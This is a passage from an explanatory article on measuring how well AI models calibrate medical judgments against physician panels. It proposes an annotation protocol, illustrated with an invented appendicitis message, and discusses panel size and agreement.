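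The Gateway also reports that the models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. Pittman writes in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* that models tuned for reasoning seldom answered 0 and tended towards extreme answers. A test with stylistic hedges is meant to detect this kind of error.

The scores measure agreement with a panel, not calibration. An answer of −1 doesn't correspond to a set number of percentage points or indicate the starting probability, so two physicians who start at 80% and 30% can both choose it. The most popular answer also earns full credit whether four or all ten panel members chose it.

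If panels react too weakly to new evidence, a model that changes its estimate by the right amount would lose points for seeming extreme. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Igoe and colleagues compared models' updates on scientific hypotheses with actual outcomes and still found that the models changed their confidence too much. A script concordance test with known outcomes for some items could settle the question for medicine.

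### An annotation protocol

No single label covers everything a calibration test needs, so annotators should record several things separately. Suppose the man writes, "Sorry to bother you, I think it might be appendicitis. The pain is on my lower right. It may have started around my navel, I'm not sure. I have no appetite." An invented record for this message could look like this:

| Label | Entry |
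|---|---|
| Findings | Pain on the lower right and loss of appetite: present. Movement of the pain: doubtful. Fever: not mentioned |
| What each hedge is about | "I think it might be": his guess at the diagnosis. "May have" and "I'm not sure": movement of the pain |
| Whether the hedge is informative | Only the hedges about movement |
| Enough information for advice? | Yes, he should go to an emergency department now |
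| Enough information for a diagnosis? | No. A question about where the pain began could help, and he also needs an examination |
| Probability of appendicitis from five physicians | 40%, 45%, 50%, 60%, 75% |

Researchers could collect these labels in six steps:

1. Two annotators mark the findings and hedges without knowing which version of the case they are reading. If they miss a change that the test writer intended, or find one that the writer didn't, the writer revises the text.
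2. Physicians judge separately whether the information is sufficient for advice and for a diagnosis. If it isn't, they name the question or examination that would help.
3. Each physician independently divides 100% among the possible diagnoses, including "something else". Different physicians read different versions of a case, so that nobody repeats an earlier estimate.
4. The panel also estimates probabilities for cases with known outcomes, which shows whether its members are overconfident. A few cases appear twice, some weeks apart, to show how consistent each physician is.
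5. The dataset keeps every physician's answers under an anonymous identifier, along with any corrected probabilities.
6. The researcher compares the model with the whole distribution, and reports results separately for cases where the physicians largely agreed and cases where they didn't.

The number of physicians matters most in the third step. If their estimates for a case have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of two physicians' estimates has a standard error of about 11 points, compared with about 5 points for ten physicians. With 100 cases in seven versions, ten physicians per version would provide 7,000 sets of probabilities. That is a large project, but HealthBench collected more than eight times as many judgments, though each was quicker to make.

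Separate records of each clinician's judgment are hard to recover later. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* needed each dermatologist's own list of diagnoses, but had to reconstruct these lists because of how the public data was structured. It used 78 of 318 suitable cases. Those 78 were less clear-cut than the 240 left out, and the dermatologists were less confident about them.

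In the example, the five physicians' estimates average 54% but range from 40% to 75%. Model estimates of 50% and 60% both fall within that range, and the panel gives little reason to prefer either. An estimate of 95% is well outside it. If 70% of such patients later turn out to have appendicitis, the researcher should replace the panel's average with 70% and keep the five original estimates to show how far the physicians were from the actual rate.
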